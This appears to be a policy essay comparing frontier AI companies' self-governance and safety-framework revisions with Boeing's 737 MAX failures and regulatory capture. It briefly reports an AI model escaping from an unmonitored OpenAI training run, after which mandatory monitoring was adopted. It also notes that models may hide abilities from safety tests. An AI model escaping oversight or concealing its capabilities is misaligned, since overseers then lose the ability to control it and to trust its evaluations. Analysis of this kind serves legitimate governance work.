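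A government that promotes AI can evidently still block a model. But when the officials making the decisions also promote the industry and favor some companies over others, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was about safety. In April the White House removed the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

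Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says the administration plans to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they will report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the public would be unlikely to notice while the center publishes nothing.

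A reasonable case for the move is that staff close to the president might have more influence than they had over Mythos, and perhaps more money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, and Kratsios told a House committee that it could "certainly benefit from more resources". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bipartisan bill would double the budget, and that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million. OpenAI has also asked for more support for the center, whereas API opposed proposals for stronger oversight offshore.

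### Who writes good practice for AI

The Frontier Model Forum is the body most like API. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. One of its founding aims was to identify best safety practices, and it has published guidance on writing safety frameworks and testing for dangerous capabilities.

No American regulator has copied the Forum's guidance into binding rules, as MMS did with API's standards. But California's SB-53 requires large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", along with national and international standards. If the biggest companies largely decide what those practices are, a framework could satisfy the law by matching what they already do.

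The American Petroleum Institute's standards ended up low partly because nearly every operator had to be able to accept them. The Frontier Model Forum has only a few rich members, so it could agree on demanding standards more easily, but it could also agree on standards that only its members can afford.

### Where the comparison with MMS is weaker

No agency collects royalties from AI models. The nearest equivalent is the government's planned 25% share of the revenue from Nvidia's sales of its H200 chip to China, which Trump announced in December 2025. Any government benefits from AI's success through growth and tax receipts, but it benefits from cars and medicines in the same way and still regulates them. The administration cares more about competing with China than about revenue from AI, and officials who fear losing that competition may be no more willing to delay a model than officials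 who collect royalties.

Unlike CAISI, the European Union's AI Office has a law to enforce. It can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, and the law provides for fines. But it also has units that promote AI innovation, so it combines the two roles much as MMS did.

The UK's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers. It has almost six times as much money as CAISSI according to Transformer, and about eight times as much according to the Associated Press. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISSI with none. Its parent department also promotes AI, and in 2025 signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their products in public services. The institute's results on GPT-6 Astra still reached the public. Publishing findings seems to be a better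 safeguard than putting testing and promotion in separate departments, at least while testers have no power to stop a release.

### The charge that safety rules favor the largest companies

Capture can also produce too much regulation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. Critics say AI companies that ask for safety laws do so for the same reason.

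In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, responded a few days later at Georgetown University. He said companies that seek both regulation and an exemption are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

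Smaller competitors agreed with him. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Cohere has its own interest in the matter, and it scored lowest in SaferAI's comparison of safety frameworks. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to discuss safety. Antitrust experts said the law already allowed companies to coordinate on preventing catastrophes.

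Ferguson's objection applies most strongly to the exemption. If the leading companies agree to slow down together, each keeps its position, and a newcomer trying to catch up may be pressured to slow down too. Amodei asked only for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, but companies that agree on the pace of development are also agreeing on how they compete.

The objection is weaker against safety rules in general. SB-53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it costs the largest companies more than their small rivals. A licensing system that covered everyone could do the opposite, because a test costing a few million dollars is trivial for OpenAI but might ruin a startup. The details of each rule matter more than whether a large company supports it.

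Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, has made the opposite criticism of the companies. She called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), and wants Congress to regulate AI. Her worry and Ferguson's are compatible, since a company could lobby for rules that burden its rivals and still resist any that would delay its own models. The government needs its own experts to tell useful requirements from expensive barriers, and it needs to let them publish their findings.

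## When a company's priorities shift toward finance

A weak regulator does less harm if the company it oversees is determined to be careful. Some Boeing employees think their company was, but that it changed after merging with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker, in 1997. They say people who cared mainly about profits gradually displaced people who cared mainly about aircraft, and that the 737 MAX was one result. Critics now make a similar claim about OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, and Anthropic, which went public in November 2026.

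### Boeing after the merger

In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters to Chicago from Seattle, where it had been close to the engineers who designed its airliners. Its president was Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas. In 2004 he told the *Chicago Tribune* that he had intended to change Boeing's culture, "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". This is the best evidence for the critics' claim, because he said it seven years before Boeing launched the MAX, so the crashes could not have influenced his account. The remark shows what he intended, though, and executives can overestimate how much they have changed a company.

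The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also cites the economist William Lazonick, who calculated that between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks, which tend to raise the share price, and $17.4 billion on dividends. Lazonick thinks this may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. But a company that can give shareholders $60 billion is not short of money, and the MAX program's records mostly show managers protecting a schedule and a training promise. If the shift toward finance caused the failures, it was probably by changing what managers thought was worth paying for.

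Several current and former employees told the committee that they had joined what they saw as an engineer's paradise, and that over the years production schedules and costs came to drive the aircraft programs. The crashes disturbed them but did not surprise them. Their accounts agree with each other, but these employees chose to contact a committee investigating two disasters, and people looking back from a disaster tend to notice the decline that led to it.

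A measure of Boeing's culture taken before and after the merger would be better evidence, but none seems to exist. The 2016 survey of Boeing's FAA representatives has no counterpart from 1996. After the crashes, Congress required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other employees saw that culture very differently, and that some employees feared retaliation if they raised concerns. Its evidence is broader than the committee's, but it describes Boeing five years after the second crash and can't show when the problem began.

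Boeing also made fatal mistakes when engineers were supposedly in charge. In 1985 a Japan Air Lines 747 crashed, killing 520 people, because Boeing's technicians had repaired its rear pressure bulkhead incorrectly seven years earlier. Two 737 crashes in 1991 and 1994 killed 157 people, and investigators eventually blamed a rudder valve that could jam. These cases don't refute the claim, since nobody says the old Boeing was perfect, but they make it harder to treat the MAX crashes as something that could only have happened after 1997.

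The committee sees a warning in the 787, which Boeing designed after the merger. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the 787's battery failures found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing, inadequate FAA oversight and authorized representatives who had missed critical deficiencies, much as later investigators did with the MAX. But the 787 was an ambitious new design, which a company obsessed with short-term profit would have been unlikely to choose. It also lost money at first. By January 2015 Boeing had lost over $26 billion building it, on top of development costs, which gave even a company run by engineers a reason to hesitate before designing another aircraft from scratch.

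### From a culture to a design decision

Critics who blame the crashes on a financial culture need to identify a decision that the older Boeing would have made differently. The obvious candidate is the 2011 decision to put new engines on the 737. The industry analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated at the time that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft.

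The history of that choice only partly fits. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees he didn't expect to re-engine the 737, because it was hard to find a compelling business case. He preferred a new small aircraft that might arrive toward the end of the decade. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, phoned Boeing's chief executive to say American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft and committed to 100 re-engined 737s. By the end of August, Boeing had launched the MAX with commitments for 496.

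So Boeing's executives at first had business reasons for wanting the new aircraft. They changed their minds when they were about to lose a major customer, which would have worried engineers too. The buybacks that Lazonick counted began two years later and did not compete for the same money. Still, the $7 billion Boeing expected to save was only about a sixth of what it later spent on its own shares, so it could probably have afforded the new aircraft if it had been willing to wait.

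A general change of culture also does not explain why MCAS was more cautious on the tanker than on the MAX, since the same finance-minded company designed both versions after the merger. But the tanker's designers had no promise to airlines about pilot training to protect. That promise explains the MAX's single sensor and low hazard rating better than anything Stonecipher said. The culture may have mattered less directly, if it made senior managers reluctant to reconsider the promise when a simulator test went badly, but no document shows that it did.

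Barkett and colleagues would be wary of this whole story for another reason. It fits what sociologists call the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers knowingly weigh the benefits of breaking a safety norm against the costs and go ahead. Barkett and colleagues think people like this explanation because it is comforting to believe that better people would have made better decisions. The *Challenger* disaster supports their view. NASA had no shareholders, but a slipping launch schedule was enough to make its managers overrule engineers. A shift toward finance can make production pressure worse, but that pressure can also be strong without it. Several safeguards at AI companies are meant to limit investors' influence, and they would do little about pressure from a race for prestige or from a sincere belief that the company must stay ahead to do good.

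### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for the common good. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. In October 2025 it converted the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that pledges to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts* describes the company as "technically under the control of a nonprofit".

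OpenAI also changed the wording of its mission. Its tax filings for 2022 and 2023 gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and gave the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI had already used almost exactly this wording in its 2018 charter, which discusses safety at length. The loss of the phrase about financial return is therefore more informative than the loss of "safely", since the phrase was plainly untrue by 2024.

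Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, sued to undo the conversion and remove Sam Altman, the chief executive. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, so no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its original purpose. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*, report that Musk's attorney planned to appeal.

In June OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) attributes the filing to a need for capital. OpenAI had raised more than $185 billion since 2015, was not close to making a profit and would reportedly use up over $100 billion more by 2029. OpenAI said some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", and in September Altman said it had delayed its plans.

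OpenAI has moved toward investors much more openly than Boeing did, but Boeing took cash out of an established business and gave it to shareholders, while AI companies raise cash from shareholders and spend it on research and computers. Lazonick's worry that shareholders drained money from engineering therefore doesn't apply to AI companies. The danger is that a company that has promised its investors enormous growth can't afford to hold back a model for long, however much it spends on safety research.

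### What departing safety staff have said

Some of the people best placed to notice a change of priorities at AI companies have resigned and explained why. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems much smarter than humans, left in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded his team. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

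Miles Brundage, later lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI until he left in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading company, nor the world was ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Because he was criticizing the whole industry, his statement is little evidence of a shift at OpenAI. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he had led research on safeguards. In his resignation letter he described how hard it was, both for himself and within the company, to let values govern actions. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

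This testimony is better in one way than the Boeing employees', because Leike and the others spoke before any disaster, so hindsight could not shape what they said. They also had something to lose, because until May 2024 OpenAI could threaten to cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticize it. After reporters revealed the practice, Altman apologized and the company dropped it. People who signed earlier may have kept quiet, so the public may not have heard all the criticism.

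On the other hand, satisfied employees rarely announce that they are staying. Leike went directly to Anthropic, a rival that marketed itself as safer, and Brundage now runs an organization that promotes outside audits. None of the three described a specific model that his company had released against the advice of its safety staff. Barkett and colleagues cite such departures as a sign that safety information does not reach the people who decide. The resignations are consistent with that explanation, but also with leaders having received the information and weighed it differently.

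### Anthropic and its new shareholders

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, partly over safety, so a shift toward finance at Anthropic would be especially telling. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion, beating the record SpaceX set in June.

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than that. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of sales at the rate of its third-quarter revenue, $16.96 billion. The immediate pressure is modest, since only $69.8 billion is due within a year and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing. But it can pay the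 later bills only if it keeps growing very fast or keeps finding investors.

Its employees have a stake in that growth too. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million, though early employees presumably hold much more than recent ones. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the charge of greed, but founders who believe in their charities still have a reason to want the shares to be worth more.

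Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might pass up profitable opportunities because of its public purpose. Boeing's president said almost the reverse in 2004. However, companies list many risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also reads the core of its business plan as using AI to build better AI, on the grounds that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If that's right, investors are funding a capability that Anthropic's own safety framework treats as a dangerous threshold.

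In February, however, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk to national security". A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given in. At the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that the money raised made it stronger. He may be right that a rich company finds it easier to say no, but Boeing was also rich when its self-certification failed.

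### The safeguards Boeing lacked

Although Boeing was an ordinary corporation, its directors were legally free to spend more on safety. They had no duty to buy back shares, and American courts rarely second-guess a board's business decisions. But nothing in the company's structure made them put safety first. When shareholders sued the directors over the MAX, a Delaware judge let the case go ahead in 2021, noting that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million.

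Public benefit status helps least with this problem because it mainly protects directors who already want to put the public first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Its directors could not have turned down Musk's very high offer merely because they thought him the wrong owner, but the directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors. The status does not push a board that wants to release a model toward caution. Head Topics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* explains that a Delaware public benefit corporation has to report on its purpose to shareholders only every other year and can keep the report private. Shareholders can sue if the board balances profit and public benefit wrongly, but people whom an unsafe model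 might harm cannot sue unless they own shares.

Nonprofit control is stronger, and OpenAI's board is the only one known to have used such a power against the head of a leading AI company. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last, and they were not trying to stop a particular model.

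When California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in 2025, OpenAI agreed that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board could halt a release, and that the company's directors would consider only the mission on safety questions. Boeing had no equivalent to the committee's power. But public accounts of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 describe them as the company's decisions, and there is no known case of the committee overruling its managers.

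Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, chosen for expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security, who hold a special share that pays them nothing. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, though news reports usually say it elects four. It helps nominate another director, who may hold the deciding vote, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must agree to that director's appointment or removal. The founders hold just over half of the votes for the remaining three seats. In a dispute with the founders, the trust can therefore rely on only three directors, one short of a majority.

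The trust can't dismiss the chief executive either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, though its directors could presumably do so if they won one more vote. The founders can get rid of the trust if all seven of them and a majority of the voting shareholders agree, according to NPR. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over delaying a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". OpenAI's employees did much the same to its board in 2023, without a clause that allowed it. The unanimity requirement gives the trust some protection, because any one founder could block its removal.

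Ordinary shareholders have little say. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, complains that this leaves no room for accountability through shareholder activism. But the arrangement also makes it harder for investors to force out cautious managers. It protects the founders whether or not they are cautious, so the public depends on their judgment.

The trust is not known to have stopped anything the founders wanted to do. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at hacking, then released a version with extra safeguards in June. Gadinis credits this to agreement between the trust and the founders, but notes that they believed they were "leading the pack" at the time. The trust was also in place in February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. If any trustee objected, the objection did not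 prevent the change.

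## Companies rewriting their own safety rules

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge may have been a sensible correction or a step toward the kind of failure Boeing had. Either way, an AI company can rewrite its own safety rules, whereas Boeing could argue that MCAS belonged in a lower hazard class but couldn't rewrite the FAA's definitions of the classes.

### A test for learning and drift

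Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a company that revises its safety rules is learning or drifting. If it is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, and it should strengthen its capability thresholds or qualify them more carefully. If it is drifting, its revisions should follow competitors' moves, its procedures should become more permissive, and it should rely more on clauses that let it adjust to rivals. They think researchers could test this on public documents, but they haven't done so.

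The table applies the test to the main revisions at three companies. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic keeps a public changelog. For Google DeepMind, the best evidence is Stelling and colleagues' comparison of two versions of its policy.

| Revision | Looser | Stricter | Stated reason | Nearby events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
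| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Longer gaps between full evaluations; no fixed safety margin | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | A year's experience with the first version | Anthropic's own review had found four lapses |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to write the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programs | Simpler to review all thresholds at each upgrade | Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro that month |
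| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | None | Insider theft adds little to the relevant risks | Claude Opus 4 came out eight days later |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | No pledge to stop regardless of rivals | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals | A lone pause could let careless rivals set the pace | Anthropic had said one threshold was getting harder to rule out |
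| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | None clear | Trustees can request outside reviews | Clarity and a better match to the threats | Anthropic held back Mythos in April |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold harder to cross; fewer staff see full reports | Public notice of redactions | Threshold hard to define; growing company | Anthropic released a safeguarded Mythos in June |
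| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Persuasion dropped; competitor clause | Reports on safeguards | Focus on the most severe harms | Reports of shorter testing; o3 came out the next day |
| OpenAI rewrite, announced August 2026 | None announced | Mandatory monitoring of the most capable training runs | Astra might have Critical cyber capability | The Hugging Face attack in July |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Vaguer thresholds; comparisons with rivals | Harmful manipulation added | None clear for the weaker wording | OpenAI had added its competitor clause in April |

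### Anthropic's revisions

In reviewing the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic admitted, among other lapses, that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the required margin between a model and the danger level. The October 2024 revision lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. The revision is hard to classify, but it is very close to normalization of deviance, because the company broke its rules, nothing bad happened, and it then changed the rules.

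But Anthropic's reasons were good. It said the three-month schedule had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. It published the lapses itself. It also began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

The May 2025 change is more suspicious because of its timing. Anthropic decided that its security standard for dangerous models did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under the standard. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic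 had made it a year earlier.

Under the test, the February 2026 rewrite is Anthropic's clearest case of drift. Anthropic weakened its promise for competitive reasons, although the available safety information weighed against doing so. Two weeks earlier, it had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen".

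In its favor, Anthropic explained the change publicly and at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with unexplained changes at other companies. Anthropic must now also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks.

The July revision exposes a weakness in the test. Anthropic decided that its threshold for automated AI research would not be crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It explained that the threshold was meant to catch runaway acceleration. Barkett and colleagues would count this qualification as a sign of learning, but it also made the threshold harder to cross. That postpones the automatic outside review too, because unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, Anthropic must obtain a review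 only if a model has crossed the threshold and the public report omits important information.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI (2025) said in February that it was already revising its framework in light of testing, expert feedback and new research. This announcement came before that spring's releases, which supports the explanation that the April version reflects what OpenAI had learned. But testing doesn't obviously explain everything in that version.

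OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing, pointing out that the framework's first version defined the most dangerous level of persuasion as a model able "to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief. Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation, much the same danger, to its own framework.

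Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Under the 2025 version of its framework, it can release a model with High capability if the safeguards are good enough. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. Experts disagreed about the new version, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it.

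The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026 is the clearest case of a company learning from its own failure. After admitting that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, OpenAI made detailed monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company mainly trying to keep up with its rivals would have little reason to choose that expense.

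OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, describes more changes. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. But these are practices, which a company can drop without amending its framework.

The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, OpenAI broke up the group that applied its old rules about a month before it announced new ones.

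Google DeepMind loosened its safety framework mostly through changes in wording. The February 2025 version said that the company "will" update its safety arguments through testing and new threat models, while the September version said it "may" do so if monitoring showed a need. The September version also stopped giving a doubling of 2020 to 2024 rates of progress as an example in its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and it replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Each change might be harmless, but together they make it harder for an outsider to show that the company broke a promise.

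Elon Musk's company xAI, which Stelling and colleagues also tracked, is a starker example. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. The final version also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards. A company can fairly change a draft, and the draft thresholds may have been too low, but xAI gave no clear justification for removing them.

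### How much the record can prove

The table covers eleven revisions, eight of them by Anthropic. Anthropic appears to revise its rules most often partly because it numbers and explains even small changes, so a company that discloses more also gives its critics more to criticize.

The dates alone prove little, because leading companies release models so often that a rival's launch shortly precedes almost any date. If, for illustration, a rival had released an important model in the month before four out of five randomly chosen dates, there would be about a 9% chance that all eleven revisions followed such a release by coincidence. Safety news is almost as frequent, so the same problem affects the learning explanation.

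The direction of the changes is better evidence. Before the Hugging Face attack, all three companies made their promises to hold back a model more conditional. Over the same period, disclosure rules mostly became stricter, with Anthropic and OpenAI promising to publish more about their models and safeguards. Learning could produce this pattern if the companies had found that their early promises to stop were badly designed. But competition would produce it too, because publishing a report costs far less than delaying a model.

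It may be more useful than either half of the test to ask whether a company loosens a rule just as one of its own models is about to trigger it. Anthropic did so in May 2025 and arguably in February 2026, and xAI did so after Grok 4. Three cases chosen with hindsight can't establish a trend. A fair test would have people rate each changed clause as looser or stricter without knowing its date, then compare the ratings with a list of model releases compiled by someone else.

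### Clauses about competitors

Barkett and colleagues expect a drifting company to entrench clauses about its rivals, and four leading companies have had such clauses. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets the company justify a release partly on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk competitors already create. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so it could in effect stop applying if a rival has an equally dangerous model.

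OpenAI says it "may adjust" its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the four conditions it sets. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions are serious, and the public admission would be embarrassing, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the other three.

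Anthropic's framework has changed the most. The May 2025 version required strict safeguards by default but let Anthropic lower them if a reckless rival made Anthropic's contribution to the risk small. Since February 2026 the default has been Anthropic's own, less ambitious plan, and the company promises to do more only in certain situations. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match them and delay its models if necessary. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay its models until it has contained the risk or lost the lead.

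Anthropic used to need evidence about its rivals before it could relax its safety rules, but now it needs such evidence before it has to be stricter. It expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know whether the conditions for being stricter are met. Companies keep most of their safety work and unreleased models secret, so Anthropic's promises to be stricter will probably seldom bind it.

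Anthropic did add a check on such arguments. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Other reports need approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy.

### The argument against pausing alone

The argument for these clauses is that a lone pause can make the world less safe. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Frontier AI companies have a better case for this than Boeing would have had, because their rivals' models might harm everyone, whereas a delay to the MAX would not have made Airbus's aircraft more dangerous.

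GovAI agrees that being honest about constraints is better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic would not follow in practice, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own safety rules.

The first problem with the defense is that every company can use it. Each tends to regard itself as the careful one, and outsiders can't easily check. Judging models by marginal risk makes this worse. If three companies each have a dangerous model, each can correctly say that its own adds little risk while the other two are available, and all three will release. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline against which the others measure themselves.

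The length of the pause matters too. OpenAI's training pause and Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 show that a company can stop temporarily without a guarantee that its rivals will follow. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), but a few weeks is unlikely to give any rival the lead. Concern about rivals is a much stronger defense for refusing a pause of a year or more, which Anthropic's old pledge could have required because it had no time limit.

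Companies can also make a pause easier to afford. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support one. It had deleted the promise by March 2025, and its changelog does not list the deletion among the notable changes. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out the deletion in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, and Anthropic's promise was the only one of its kind in the five frameworks they reviewed. Anthropic has since committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, so a long pause would now be far more expensive than it needed to be.

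If the problem is that a company can't be careful alone without falling behind its competitors, the answer is a rule that covers all of them. Anthropic agrees, and recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of every relevant frontier developer. OpenAI proposed shared standards in December 2026 but, InfoCom reports, did not say how to enforce them. It also suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, which come from its internal code.

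### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. A company could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency across companies.

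OpenAI scored 33%, just behind Anthropic. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that copied the best provision in any framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The weakest area was risk analysis, where such a company would score only 39%. The median score for planned protections against losing control of an AI system was 6%.

Small differences between the scores mean little. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% but Meta only 5%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third in SaferAI's ranking with 24%. Changes over time are more useful because SaferAI kept its criteria fixed. Google DeepMind's and xAI's revisions lowered their scores on several criteria.

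Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model, though a clear procedure doesn't commit a company to a particular decision. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. Anthropic has since promised that reviewers of its Risk Reports may publish their criticisms, as long as they protect confidential information.

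Collman and colleagues reviewed frameworks from five companies, including OpenAI's 2023 version, for an estimate of total risk. They found that none stated how much risk was acceptable or described a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Several companies also wrote as if tests could establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, but tests establish only a lower limit, because testers may fail to draw out an ability or the model may hide it.

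Collman and colleagues think that building superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, so they would probably reject any risk estimate a company produced. Their criticism doesn't depend on that belief. NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop, and outsiders can dispute both. A company that gives neither a risk estimate nor a fixed limit can accept more risk from one model to the next without changing its framework.

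## What it means that frontier AI has no certifying regulator

Boeing misjudged the risk from MCAS, but FAA regulations determined how much risk was acceptable. An AI company both assesses the risk from its models and decides how much is acceptable. Critics conclude that AI is in a worse position than Boeing was. Defenders of voluntary frameworks can argue instead that a failure of delegated certification offers few lessons for AI companies, because no government has delegated any authority to them.

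### What the FAA had

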